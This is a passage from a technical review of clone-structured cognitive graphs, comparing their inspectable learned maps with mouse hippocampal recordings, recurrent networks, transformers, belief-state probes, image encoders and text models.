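The broadest comparison includes real brains. In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025) trained 11 mice to run on a ball through a virtual corridor 230 cm long. The corridor had two reward zones, with grey walls before, between and after them. On "near" trials the first zone gave water, and on "far" trials the second did. The two trial types differed visibly only in a 40-cm pattern near the start, so a mouse had to remember the pattern through the grey stretch that followed. The mice licked everywhere at first, but over about nine daily sessions they learned to lick only near the correct zone.

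Meanwhile, the researchers recorded from CA1, a part of the hippocampus, and followed about 4,000 neurons per mouse across sessions. For each 5 cm of track, they listed the average activity of every neuron. Correlating two of these lists shows how similarly the hippocampus responds to two places. A correlation of 1 means the same pattern, and 0 means unrelated patterns.

In the first session, most mice had similar activity in all the grey stretches, rather like a model with one clone for grey. By the third session, activity differed much more from one grey stretch to another. Activity on the two tracks then separated too, usually first in the grey stretch before the far zone and later in the one before the near zone. This order is an average, and some mice had quite distinct activity from the beginning. In most mice, activity at the start and end of the track stayed similar across the two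 tracks. An efficient map would also keep these parts alike, because after a reward the mouse can't tell which kind of trial comes next until it reaches the next pattern. Sun and colleagues call the result an orthogonalized state machine, a set of states with nearly unrelated activity and learned transitions between them.

Three of the mice later learned new patterns at the start of the track. They needed 147 trials on average, compared with 483 for the original pair of patterns, and their neurons responded much as before everywhere except at the pattern. A CSCG can reuse its transition table in much the same way.

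Sun and colleagues then trained several models on the same task, with one symbol for each 10 cm of track. The CSCG had 100 clones per symbol. It received no actions, so strictly speaking it was a cloned HMM. Its graph had a shared section that split into two branches, one for each kind of trial, which later rejoined. To compare the models with the mice, the researchers calculated correlations between the two tracks, using clone probabilities for the CSCG and unit activity for the networks.

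The alternatives included recurrent networks, which update a list of unit activities at every step; the LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps; and a transformer, which can access earlier inputs directly. The models labelled "softmax" in the table are recurrent networks whose unit activities are positive, sum to one and are weighted towards the most active units. The Hebbian network consists of spiking neurons that compete in a similar way and learn by the local rule of Kappel and colleagues.

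| Model | Runs | Tracks separated at the end? | Same order as the average mouse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSCG | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Recurrent, exponential softmax | 42 | Yes | No |
| Recurrent, polynomial softmax | 47 | Yes | No |
| Hebbian | 10 | Yes | No |
| Recurrent, rectified linear (ReLU) | 10 | No | – |
| LSTM | 10 | No | – |
| Transformer | 10 | No | – |

Recurrent networks with sigmoid units also predicted accurately without separating their states. So accurate models of a small world with two corridors don't always develop distinct states, though some models other than CSCGs do.

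To determine the order in which the regions separated, Sun and colleagues measured when the correlation in each reached 0.3. They used fewer runs for this comparison: 18 of the CSCG, 8 of the Hebbian network, and 15 and 39 of the two softmax networks. In the Hebbian and softmax networks, the region before the near zone often separated first, or at the same time as the other region.

The CSCG's match with the mice depends partly on a choice about the input. A mouse can see the reward zone and taste the water at the same time, but the model takes one symbol at a time. Sun and colleagues put the visual symbol first, reasoning that a mouse sees the zone before reaching it. When they put the water first, the CSCG learned the same final graph, but the stretch before the near zone often separated first, unlike in the mice. The order in which the stretches separate is therefore weaker evidence for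 the CSCG than the final graph is.

### Why accurate predictions don't require separate states

A recurrent network's prediction depends only on weighted sums of its unit activities, $Wh$, where $h$ is the vector of activities and $W$ is the matrix of weights. The smallest recurrent networks of Sun and colleagues had 200 units and seven outputs, so their activity could vary in at least 193 independent directions without changing the prediction.

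Suppose the activity is $h_1=s+a$ on the near track and $h_2=s+b$ on the far track. The shared part $s$ lies in a direction that $W$ ignores, so $Ws=0$. Let $a$ and $b$ have length 1, let $s$ have length 3, and let all three be at right angles to one another. The network predicts from $Wa$ in one case and $Wb$ in the other, and these can be completely different. But the cosine similarity of the two states, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, is

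$$\frac{h_1\cdot h_2}{|h_1|\,|h_2|}=\frac{9}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}}=0.9.$$

The states look nearly the same, but the small difference between them is enough for the network, and its recurrent connections can carry that difference from step to step.

A CSCG can't do this. If it had only one clone for the last grey segment before the near zone, that clone would carry no information about which pattern the mouse had seen, and the model couldn't reliably predict whether water was coming. To predict correctly it has to use different clones on the two tracks, and when all the probability is on a single clone, the beliefs on the two tracks don't overlap. The softmax networks have a similar constraint, because a few active units take up most of the total activity and leave little for a large shared background. Sun and colleagues also got an LSTM to separate the tracks by adding a penalty for correlated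 activity during training. So distinct states can come from competition between units, or from a training goal that rewards them, without EM or explicit probabilities.

Training puts even less pressure on the transformer to keep distinct states. On both tracks, the same symbols follow the pattern until the mouse is inside the near zone. The transformer doesn't have to carry a memory of the pattern through the grey stretch, because it can attend to the pattern later, when the prediction depends on it. Sun and colleagues measured its activity just before the output, where two situations with the same next symbol can look alike even if earlier layers distinguish them.

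A network can also separate its states without being readable. The correlations show that activity differs between two known places on the tracks, but not how the network's states connect. In a softmax network, a researcher would still have to record which units are active, count the moves between them and draw the result. The mice are a more extreme case. Sun and colleagues compressed the activity of thousands of neurons into a three-dimensional plot, which came to resemble a ring with two strands along part of it. The plot shows which states follow one another, but not the connections between neurons that produce the sequence. In a CSCG, the transition table is itself the set of connections that produces the sequence.

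### Building a map into a transformer

A dense network may contain a good map that becomes visible once the network has to use discrete states. *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (2024) tested this in rooms of 15 by 20 squares with four colours and a repeated 4-by-4 patch, much like the rooms used for CSCGs. Three of its five authors had also worked on the 2021 CSCG paper.

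The model is a transformer with a "discrete bottleneck". After each observation, the transformer produces a vector summarising the walk so far, and the bottleneck replaces this vector with the nearest of 1,000 learned codes. The model then predicts the next observation from the code and the next action. To build a map, the researchers count how often each code follows each other code under each action and drop the rare transitions.

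The comparison covered several versions over ten rooms. In the planning test, each model had to find a valid route shorter than a random walk the agent had already taken. The last column shows how far the extracted map is from the true one, where 0 means the two graphs are identical.

| Model | Next observation correct | Shorter route found | Distance from true map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 99.0% | 29.5% | – |
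| LSTM | 98.9% | 32.0% | – |
| Bottleneck, predicts one observation | 98.9% | 6.6% | 0.532 |
| Bottleneck, predicts three observations | 99.1% | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| Bottleneck, predicts one observation and the next code | 98.7% | 99.2% | 0.118 |

The planning scores of the first two models don't show that they lack a map. These models had to plan by generating 100 random walks and checking which ones seemed to reach the target, while a standard shortest-path program found routes on the bottleneck models' maps.

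The three bottleneck models saw the same rooms and predicted almost equally well, but only two produced good maps. The model with the bad map predicted only one observation ahead, so its code had to record only what lies one step away in each direction. Two squares with identical-looking neighbours can therefore share a code, which creates false shortcuts on the map. Of the other two models, one predicted three observations ahead and the other predicted the next code, and both tasks require the model to tell such squares apart.

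A CSCG that merged the same two squares would soon make mistakes, because it computes its next state only from the current one. The transformer avoids these mistakes because it reads the whole walk again at the next step and recovers whatever the last code left out. For a good map, discrete states must therefore also contain all the information the model will need later. A CSCG's states do so by design, while a transformer's do only if the training goal requires it.

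With the right training goal, the transformer's map of a small room can be about as clear as a CSCG's. The published picture of the room makes it look even clearer, because the researchers placed each node at its true location. They also tested a cube, which they drew with the Kamada-Kawai algorithm without using true positions.

After training on more than 5,000 small rooms that differed only in their colours, the bottleneck model produced nearly correct maps of new rooms without changing its weights, whereas a CSCG has to relearn its emissions in each new room.

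### The street map inside a taxi network

A plain transformer may also contain a map that nobody has found yet. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The true map, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, is far larger than a CSCG test room. The networks nearly always predicted a legal turn. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from one network's routes contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the true map.

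Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the same network's internal activity and found a much better map. They averaged the activity over visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave each intersection a characteristic direction. For 99.6% of intersections, these directions identified the intersection correctly at least 90% of the time on new routes.

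They looked for streets by inserting one intersection's direction into the network, giving it a move, and checking which intersection's direction grew most. That intersection was the correct next one for 76.6% of streets. A separate linear decoder for each move, trained on other intersections, found the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time.

The network also uses this map. When Beckmann and colleagues replaced the direction for the taxi's current intersection with the direction for another, the network usually chose the move that would have been right from the new location. It did so in more than half of the tests for 94% of the intersections they could test. The bad map of 2024 came mostly from moments when the network lost track of the taxi's location. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection raised the share of routes with no illegal moves from 91.5% to 97.3%.

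This overturns the earlier conclusion for that network, and it is strong evidence that overlapping states do not by themselves make a dense network unreadable. But to find the map, the researchers needed the taxi's true location at every step so they knew which visits to average. Someone without a street plan could not use this method, but could still draw a CSCG's graph.

The same architecture trained on the same city can produce a network with a clear internal map or one with hardly any, depending on the training routes. The network with the good map was trained on random walks. Another network of the same size, trained on slightly perturbed shortest routes, had usable directions for only 17.1% of intersections, and the linear decoders found the next intersection only 12.2% of the time. This second network was also trained on about a third as many routes, so the comparison doesn't isolate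 the effect of the kind of route.

The training goal matters too. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue that a transformer has no built-in reason to compress its history into a compact state, because it can always look back at earlier symbols. They therefore add a second task. The transformer learns to predict the next symbol as usual, while a small extra network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next symbol. They prove that if training succeeds perfectly at both tasks, the internal state contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. A CSCG's belief has to serve as this kind of summary by design.

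Beckmann and colleagues tested this method on the taxi routes, using smaller networks trained on random walks. The decoders found the correct next intersection 81.9% of the time with ordinary training and 94.8% with the extra task. But the proof doesn't show that the state will be sparse or labelled, so a researcher still needs a decoder to read it.

### Reading beliefs with a probe

Another line of research looks for the network's belief about where it is, rather than a map. Shai, Marzen and colleagues started it in 2024 with *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, whose title is its main finding. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. Researchers train a transformer on the output of a known hidden Markov model. They calculate what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state at each step,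 and test whether a linear formula, called a probe, can recover those beliefs from the network's activity.

How readable a transformer is can depend on which layer is examined. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) used a small hidden Markov model. The possible beliefs about that model's hidden state form a fractal when plotted. The transformer's final layer matched this fractal, but an intermediate layer showed a markedly different one, which the network computes on the way to its answer. Someone who looked only at the intermediate layer could mistake a step in the calculation for the belief itself.

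Newer studies use more complicated hidden worlds. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), two small random processes influence each other, and a probe recovers the beliefs about each with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hides a variable with eight states in realistic text. There, the probe reached an $R^2$ of only 0.49 at the best layer. It picked the true state 57.7% of the time, while the ideal observer did so 76.2% of the time.

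These experiments differ in too many ways to compare the scores directly, but they suggest that a simple world makes a transformer easier to read too, so readability probably depends partly on the world. A probe also needs the correct beliefs as a target, which the researchers calculate from a hidden Markov model they already have. A CSCG learns its own hidden states and outputs its belief in each one, although those states may duplicate or merge the real ones.

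### Cloned and ordinary hidden Markov models

An ordinary hidden Markov model (HMM) is easier to compare with a CSCG than a neural network is, because it differs mainly in having to learn its emissions. A neural network differs in so many ways that it is hard to tell which ones matter. Dedieu and colleagues compared ordinary and cloned HMMs on their toy machine, in which the first symbol of each stretch determines the last. Both models had the same number of hidden states and started from random transition tables.

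With four symbols between the first and the last, the cloned HMM scored 0.502 bits per symbol, almost the optimum of 0.500, while the ordinary HMM scored 0.657. The gap is nearly one bit per six-symbol stretch, about as much as guessing the last symbol would add. Both models used standard EM, so the cloned HMM's fixed emissions explain the gap here.

With seven symbols in between, the fixed emissions no longer helped. The ordinary HMM and the cloned HMM both scored 0.556 under standard EM, and the cloned HMM came close to the optimum only with online EM. The two models also tied under standard EM at both longer distances. Dedieu and colleagues did not train the ordinary HMM with online EM, so it is unclear whether it would have caught up. The results therefore show that the training method matters at these distances, but they don't show whether the fixed emissions matter.

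The cloned HMM's advantage is more consistent on the bracket task. In the version with up to 20 clones per symbol, it scored 1.172 with standard EM, while the ordinary HMM scored 1.384. However, convergence problems limited the ordinary HMM to a few tens of training rounds.

Dedieu and colleagues also tried an LSTM on modified versions of the two tasks. On the toy machine, the LSTM scored 0.535 and the cloned HMM with online EM scored 0.512. On the brackets, they scored 1.211 and 1.191. The LSTM used default settings, so these small gaps are weak evidence of which kind of model predicts better.

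Two models with the same score can differ in how easy they are to read. At 0.556 bits, both HMMs have missed the same connection. In the cloned HMM, every node has one fixed symbol, so an inspector should be able to see that the paths from the two starting symbols have merged. In the ordinary HMM, a node may emit several symbols, so the inspector has to consult a second table to find out what it stands for. The cloned HMM's labels are built into the model, so they are there even when training fails. Whether the connections between nodes are right depends on the training, though not on EM in particular, since Nikzad and colleagues recovered room layouts with gradient descent.

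## Does the graph stay readable when the input is images?

A CSCG can't take a photograph as an observation, because each clone emits one symbol from a list that the designer fixes before training. A 64-by-64-pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers, and a real camera almost never produces the same image twice. If every distinct image were its own symbol, no symbol would recur. The model would learn a chain with one node for each step of the walk, which wouldn't show when the agent had returned to a place.

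Whole images can serve as symbols only if the same view always produces an identical file. Guntupalli and colleagues relied on this in One-Shot StreetLearn, a navigation task built from street photographs. The software represents each photograph as a unique string, which they used as the observation. After exploring a neighbourhood, their agent reached its goals in an average of 4.8 steps, which is optimal. But no two views in this task looked alike, and the model never had to recognise a place from a slightly different picture.

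### From images to symbols

In other cases, a vector quantizer has to supply the symbols. The simplest kind uses K-means clustering. It stores $K$ reference images, called centroids, and assigns each image to the nearest one. It then moves each centroid to the average of the images assigned to it, and repeats both steps. Each image's symbol is the number of its nearest centroid.

Guntupalli and colleagues derive this procedure from an extended CSCG, in which a clone emits a symbol and the symbol produces an image by adding random noise to its centroid. They first treat all transitions as equally likely, so that the order of the images doesn't matter. Training the centroids then means maximising

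$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{M_k}{H}\,\mathcal{N}(x_n\mid\mu_k,\sigma^2 I),$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centroid of symbol $k$, $M_k$ is its number of clones, $H$ is the total number of clones and $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise. K-means is a fast approximate way to do this. In the formula, $M_k/H$ is the share of images that the model expects in cluster $k$, so each symbol should get clones in proportion to the size of its cluster. EM then learns the transitions as if the symbols had been there from the start.

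K-means compares pixels and doesn't use what the agent did before and after each image. It may put a grey door in the same cluster as a grey wall, or put two views of one doorway in different clusters because the light differs.

### Six simulated rooms

Guntupalli and colleagues tested this method in six simulated 3D rooms. The agent could move forward one metre or turn 90 degrees left or right, and it saw a 64-by-64-pixel colour image of the view ahead. Some rooms had ramps and ledges, which the agent could drop off but not climb back up. In each room, the researchers recorded a random walk of 100,000 steps, sorted the images into 50 clusters and trained a CSCG on the result.

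The learned graphs have four nodes for each location, one per heading, as in the symbolic rooms that an agent explores by turning. Some also have false connections. Guntupalli and colleagues publish drawings of the graphs but not their precision or recall, so it is hard to say how close they are to the true graphs.

They don't give the number of locations either, but one of their later experiments gives a rough upper limit. They joined four of the rooms into a larger environment, which an agent could cover in about 10,000 steps by always seeking out the least explored action. If that means trying all three actions at every location and heading, the four rooms together have at most about 830 locations. The real number is probably much lower, because the agent had to retrace its steps.

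The graphs remained useful when every image changed, which shows that their connections don't depend on one particular set of symbols. The researchers gave the rooms new colours and lighting, ran K-means again and relearned which symbol went with which node. They then checked which of the six graphs best predicted each new room. The correct graph predicted best in all six cases, usually within 1,000 steps and always within 2,000, while learning a room from scratch took about 50,000.

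The larger environment was much harder. Starting from the graphs of the rooms, the model recovered all the connections in 10,000 steps. Its average loss on new walks was 0.17 per observation (lower is better). A model that started from nothing scored 4.27 after the same number of steps, hardly better than the 4.38 for guessing evenly among the 80 symbols, and still scored 1.21 after 30,000. But the researchers helped the successful model considerably by supplying exact graphs of the rooms instead of learned ones, marking the possible exits and entrances, and using the agent's true position to plan the training walk.

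### Learning the symbols and the map together

With K-means, the clusters can't improve if they turn out to be bad for the map. Nikzad and colleagues replaced K-means with a vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), a neural network that they can train together with the CSCG. Its encoder uses three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, to turn each image into a vector of 32 numbers, $z_n$. A codebook holds $K$ vectors of the same length, $e_1,\ldots,e_K$, and the one nearest to $z_n$ determines the image's symbol. A decoder then reconstructs the image from that codebook vector. The reconstruction errors train the encoder to keep the features that distinguish one image from another.

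Choosing the nearest code causes a problem for gradient descent. A small change to the encoder usually leaves the symbol as it was, so the map's loss doesn't change and gives the encoder no direction in which to improve. Nikzad and colleagues therefore give each symbol a probability that falls with distance:

$$\rho_n(k)=\frac{\exp(-|z_n-e_k|^2/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(-|z_n-e_j|^2/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the probability falls, and they use $\tau=1$. If $s(v)$ is the symbol of clone $v$, the forward pass becomes

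$$\alpha_{n+1}(v)=\rho_{n+1}(s(v))\sum_u\alpha_n(u)\,T(u,a_n,v).$$

When $\rho$ gives one symbol a probability of one, this is the ordinary forward pass. Otherwise, clones of several symbols can be active at once, and the map can influence how the encoder reads an image.

Suppose the encoder sees a badly written 4 and assigns probability 0.6 to a 9 and 0.4 to a 4. The transition table predicts a 4 with probability 0.95 and a 9 with probability 0.05, based on the agent's earlier steps. Multiplying the two probabilities for each digit gives 0.38 for the 4 and 0.03 for the 9, so the combined probability of a 4 is 0.38/0.41, or 0.93. The gradient then moves the encoder's output for this image towards the code for 4.

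The VQ-VAE first trains alone, so that the symbols are fairly stable before the map depends on them. The VQ-VAE and the map then train together. Finally, the researchers freeze the encoder and refine the transition table using only the nearest symbol for each image.

The joint phase can fail badly because the encoder can minimize the map's loss by giving every image the same symbol, which the CSCG then predicts perfectly. Only the reconstruction loss counteracts this, and the map's loss can easily outweigh it because the map's loss is summed over the steps, while the reconstruction loss is averaged. For example, a table that gives four symbols equal probability has a loss of 1.39 per step, or about 355 over a training stretch of 256 steps.

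Nikzad and colleagues prevent this collapse mainly by dividing the map's loss by the number of steps. They also raise the loss's weight gradually over the first quarter of the joint phase, and add a penalty of $\log K$ minus the entropy of the symbols' average use. The penalty is zero if the encoder uses all symbols equally often and largest if it uses only one. They say this balancing determines whether the model learns a map or a single symbol.

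### Four worlds of handwritten digits

Each place in the four test worlds has a digit, and on every visit the agent sees a newly sampled handwritten example of it from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The number of states includes one that marks the end of a sequence. Purity is the share of steps on which the active clone is at its main place.

| World | Places | Symbols | States | State-to-place purity | Map F1 |
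|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-by-4 room with four digits | 16 | 4 | 21 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Maze with narrow corridors | 19 | 6 | 31 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6-by-6 room with identical interior | 36 | 10 | 57 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Two overlapping rooms | 87 | 10 | 151 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The F1 scores depend on the traffic cutoff described earlier, but they are close to perfect for maps learned from images that never repeat. The symbols at each place were also consistent, with an entropy of 0.09 to 0.18 nats. That corresponds to an unusual symbol on roughly 1% to 4% of visits if the errors are spread evenly over the places.

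Nikzad and colleagues made the task easier by using what they knew about these worlds. They gave the codebook four codes for the room with four digits. In the 6-by-6 room, they gave the interior digit extra clones by hand. The K-means rule of Guntupalli and colleagues would have done this automatically, because that digit's images are the most common. During the first phase, Nikzad and colleagues also allow an extra loss that trains the encoder to classify the digits correctly. They say that the encoder learns usable symbols without this loss, but they don't compare maps learned with and without it. They also don't compare joint training with a VQ-VAE trained alone and then frozen, so it is unclear how much the map's influence on perception helped.

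The models also seem to have used almost all their clones. For the three larger worlds, they had 1.6, 1.6 and 1.7 clones available per place, about as many as they used for a typical place. With more clones, they might therefore have produced more duplicates and a more cluttered drawing.

The most important limit is that a handwritten digit is already a symbol. The encoder only has to undo the variation in handwriting, and the right number of categories is fixed in advance, which isn't true of a kitchen or a street. Nikzad and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only static, two-dimensional grids, with no 3D views or visually richer scenes.

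*Learning Successor Features with Distributed Hebbian Temporal Memory* (Dzhivelikian, Kuderov and Panov, 2023) describes a harder test, in which an agent using a CSCG had to find a ball in a simulated 10-by-10-metre room. The agent received first-person images sorted into 50 K-means clusters. It improved only slowly over 1,000 episodes, while agents using the researchers' own memory model reached the ball reliably after about 150. But the CSCG learned from at most 40,000 actions, fewer than half the steps that Guntupalli and colleagues used for each room. The researchers also measured how quickly the agent reached the ball, so their results don't show whether the graph was right.

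Dzhivelikian and colleagues also tried a richer encoder, which describes each image with five variables that can each take 50 values. It typically produced more than 1,000 different combinations, which they judged to be too many symbols for a CSCG.

Few if any tests of cloned HMMs seem to use natural video or physical robots. Nikzad and colleagues mention an independent open-source toolkit from 2025 that combines an image network with a gradient-trained CSCG, but its image experiment classifies digits rather than recovering a map. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) still uses tile colours as observations.

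### What a misread image does to the graph

A clone can emit only one symbol, so a place whose images receive two symbols needs at least two nodes. If the encoder misreads 4% of the images there at random, each arrow from a neighbouring place splits, with 96% of its probability going to the main node and 4% to the other. Both nodes lead to the same places. The method described in the section on recovery for finding duplicates would miss them because it compares only clones of the same symbol, so an inspector also has to look for nodes with different symbols but the same neighbours.

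Rare misreadings may not each have their own node. In the world with 87 places and ten symbols, the encoder could misread each place in nine ways, giving 783 combinations, but the model has only 63 more clones than places. One clone may therefore have to represent misread images from several places, and the graph then shows connections between places that aren't neighbours. This could explain some of the weak false connections in these models, and why activity is most divided in the rarely used clones. A traffic cutoff hides most such errors, since 4% of the visits to one of 87 places is only about 0.05% of all steps.

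Persistent errors are more visible. If evening light changes the symbol at every place in a 36-place room, the correct graph for prediction has 72 nodes, one copy of the room for day and one for evening, because an evening symbol predicts more evening symbols. But a reader who expects a floor plan will see two rooms.

The quantizer can also make the opposite error and give one symbol to two kinds of scene, such as a door and a window. The CSCG can still separate them by context, just as it separates two identical red squares, if the symbol has enough clones and the surroundings differ. If the surroundings don't differ, the two scenes share a node. A person could tell two otherwise identical walls apart by a fire extinguisher on one of them, but if the quantizer gives both walls the same symbol, training on the symbols can't add the extinguisher to the graph.

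Using more symbols makes this error less likely, but it also makes the model more likely to split one place into several nodes. Another option is to keep the encoder's uncertainty. Raju and colleagues note that a CSCG can take a probability for each symbol as input when observations are noisy. An occasional misreading then doesn't require a separate node. However, clones of every symbol may be active at each step, so with 150 clones the forward pass has to consider 22,500 pairs instead of 225.

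### Does an encoder make the graph less inspectable?

Once the encoder is frozen, a person can use and edit the graph as before. Readers of the original CSCGs also had to look up what each symbol stood for. With images, they can look at the pictures that the encoder assigned to each symbol. Checking 10 or even 50 symbols this way is much easier than interpreting the internal activity of a whole network. They can also sort the pictures by node. If two clones of one symbol have visibly different pictures, the quantizer has merged two kinds of scene.

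But these pictures show only how the encoder has behaved so far. It has no symbol for "unknown", so it assigns every new image to the nearest code, even an image of something it has never encountered. Someone who reads a node as "doorway" is predicting how the encoder, a neural network, will classify future images, and the graph contains no evidence about that. If the encoder misclassifies an image, the agent can believe it is at the wrong node even when every connection in the drawing is correct.

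Joint training also weakens one of the best checks on a map, which is to test the model's predictions on a new walk. An inspector can do this without knowing the true layout, but the test is reliable only if the symbols are fixed in advance. If the encoder learns them, the model can improve its score by making them easier to predict. A completely collapsed model, which gives every image the same symbol, would score perfectly. The inspector could instead use the decoder to turn each predicted symbol into an image and compare it with what the agent saw. A collapsed model would fail this test because it would predict the same blurred picture everywhere.

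I think the connections remain inspectable, while the labels now need a separate check that gets harder as the scenes get richer.

Moving objects are another difficulty. Nikzad and colleagues suggest handling them with a recurrent network that works alongside the CSCG. The graph would then show the layout of a building but not where the people in it are, even though the agent's next move may depend on both.

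## What happens as the world grows larger and less like a room?

The worlds in the last section were still rooms, even though the observations were images. With text, the model needs no encoder because characters are already symbols, but English has no physical layout like a room's.

### A graph of *Paradise Lost*

Dedieu and colleagues trained cloned HMMs to predict the next character in eight English texts, including *Moby-Dick*, *War and Peace* and *Paradise Lost*. They kept only the 26 letters and the space. Each model had 30,000 hidden states, or about 1,100 clones per character. On seven of the eight texts, the cloned HMM predicted better than the three other kinds of sequence model they tried, including LSTMs.

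With 30,000 states, the transition matrix has 900 million entries. In the model of *Paradise Lost*, Dedieu and colleagues could set about 99% of them to zero without affecting its performance. The graph would still be cluttered, because the remaining 1% is about 9 million arrows, an average of 300 per node, whereas a square in a grid room has at most four neighbours.

Decoding would leave far fewer arrows. The training text has 382,942 characters, so the most probable path through it uses at most 382,941 different transitions, or fewer than 13 per node on average. That is still too many to draw on one page.

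Dedieu and colleagues instead divided the graph with Infomap, a community detection algorithm that looks for groups of nodes where a random walker tends to stay for a long time. The communities corresponded to words or parts of words. Short, frequent words had their own communities, while longer, rarer words shared theirs with words that contain some of the same letters.

The published figure shows a few of these communities, including one that produces both "battle" and "rattle", although "rattle" never appears in the training text. The model can produce "rattle" because it uses the same clone of *t* in "battle" as in words that contain "rat", such as "grateful" and "generate". Someone looking at this community can see that the model will accept a new word, and why.

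The model can use such recombinations. In another test, Dedieu and colleagues took common words that the *Moby-Dick* model had never seen, scrambled all but the first and last letters, and used the model to restore the original order. It recovered 74.1% of the four-letter words but only 21.6% of the eight-letter ones.

The figure is weaker evidence that the graph as a whole is readable, because it shows only a selection. It doesn't show how many communities there are, how large they get, or how many of them spell something recognisable. Dedieu and colleagues say that some communities produce many word-like combinations that are completely new, and a community with dozens of near-words would be hard to label. The figure also leaves out the arrows between communities, which represent what the model has learned about which word follows which. And any graph of English letters will look meaningful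 in places, since even a crude model would have a path that spells "the".

A fairer test would pick communities at random, ask people what each one can produce, and compare their answers with the model's own output.

Text also changes what counts as a mistake. In a room, two places with different futures shouldn't share a clone, and an experimenter can check whether they do by using the floor plan. In text, sharing a clone of *t* is useful if it leads to "rattle" and harmful if it leads to a string that isn't a word, but both kinds of sharing look the same in the graph. Legibility and faithfulness still make sense for text, but recovery can't be measured because no one has a true graph of English to compare with the learned one.

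### Thirteen algorithms in one graph

Large language models can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. In *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* (2023), Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues used CSCGs to study how this might work, partly because they could inspect the graphs.

The main dataset contains 13 operations on lists and matrices, such as reversing a list or repeating each item. Five phrases describe each operation. A training sequence consists of one phrase followed by ten worked examples, with items drawn from 676 two-letter tokens. In the tests, the items are tokens the model has never seen.

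The model handles new tokens much as it handles a new room. It keeps its transitions and changes which symbol some clones emit. Brackets and slashes appear where the model predicts them, so their clones keep their symbols. Where the model predicts one token with high confidence but another appears, the clones of the predicted token become candidates for the new one. EM then updates only those clones' emissions.

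This process can also identify the operation. Suppose the prompt shows the list *a b c d* followed by *d c b a*. The brackets fit several operations, including reversing the list and moving every item one place forward. In the part of the graph that reverses lists, the slot for the first item covers the start of the input and the end of the output, and the prompt has *a* in both places. In the part that moves items forward, the first item should reappear in second place, where the prompt has *c*. EM therefore splits that slot evenly between *a* and *c*, and it splits the slot for the third item in the same way. Four of the eight tokens then have a probability of one half, so this explanation is 16 times less probable than reversal.

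Swaminathan and colleagues drew the graph with the Kamada-Kawai algorithm, which produced 13 loosely connected clusters, one for each operation. They knew in advance that there should be 13. They also made a separate drawing of the part that reverses lists, a small circuit that a reader can follow from one bracket to the next. The drawing of the whole graph gives an overview but doesn't show how an operation works, and a reader would have to follow individual paths to find out which cluster does what.

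The model's size is reported as the number of clones for each distinct context in which a token occurs. This makes its total number of nodes hard to compare with that of a room model, but it needs at least one node for each of the 676 tokens. Performance depended heavily on having many more clones than contexts.

| Clones per context | Correct when given an instruction | Correct when given one example |
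|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 9% |
| 1 | 54% | 49% |
| 3 | 89% | 91% |

The most accurate model in the table is also the largest, which makes it harder to read. The extra clones help EM avoid poor solutions, as they do on smaller problems, but they also give the reader more nodes and probably more duplicates.

Some of the failures in the paper should be easy to explain with a graph. When asked to "flip the list" S, E, J, one model returned S, S, E, E, J, J. The failures with reversal probably come from a smaller model, because the largest one reversed every list correctly when given an instruction. Swaminathan and colleagues say that training had connected the instruction to the wrong operation, possibly because the same slash separates every instruction from its list. If two instructions lead to the same clone of the slash, the model's state no longer shows which instruction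 came before it. An inspector could find this mistake by following the path from the instruction, but Swaminathan and colleagues offer it as an explanation of wrong answers, not as an error first noticed in the drawing.

Swaminathan and colleagues also trained a CSCG on a large collection of ordinary English. After one sentence about life on other "terras", the model could use the new word in place of "planets". The paper gives five such examples but no drawing of this model's graph.

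### How situations multiply

Part of the trouble is that a CSCG has a flat state, with one node for each whole situation. The graph of the four-lap track in an earlier section has 48 nodes, one for each of the 12 positions on each of the four laps. Every additional variable the model has to represent multiplies the number of nodes again.

Consider a room with 48 squares, three doors that can be open or shut, and two objects that can each be on any square. If the model has to remember all of this, the number of situations is

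$$48\times 2^3\times 48^2=884{,}736.$$

The complete graph would contain 18,432 copies of the floor plan, one for each arrangement of doors and objects. Each copy would be as easy to read as the graph of the original room. Arrows between copies would show what happens when the agent opens a door or moves an object.

Such a graph would also be hard to edit. Suppose someone locks the first door, and an overseer wants to remove the agent's belief that it can open the door from a particular square. The graph has a separate "open" arrow for every arrangement of the other two doors and both objects, so the overseer has to remove 4 × 2,304 = 9,216 arrows.

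Learning it would be even harder. A 50,000-step walk, the length George and colleagues used for a room of 48 squares, can visit fewer than 6% of the situations. The training data would include none of the rest, even if it showed each door both open and shut many times.

A factored description uses a separate variable for each part of the situation. Here it would list 48 values for the agent's position, two for each door and 48 for each object, or 48 + 6 + 96 = 150 values.

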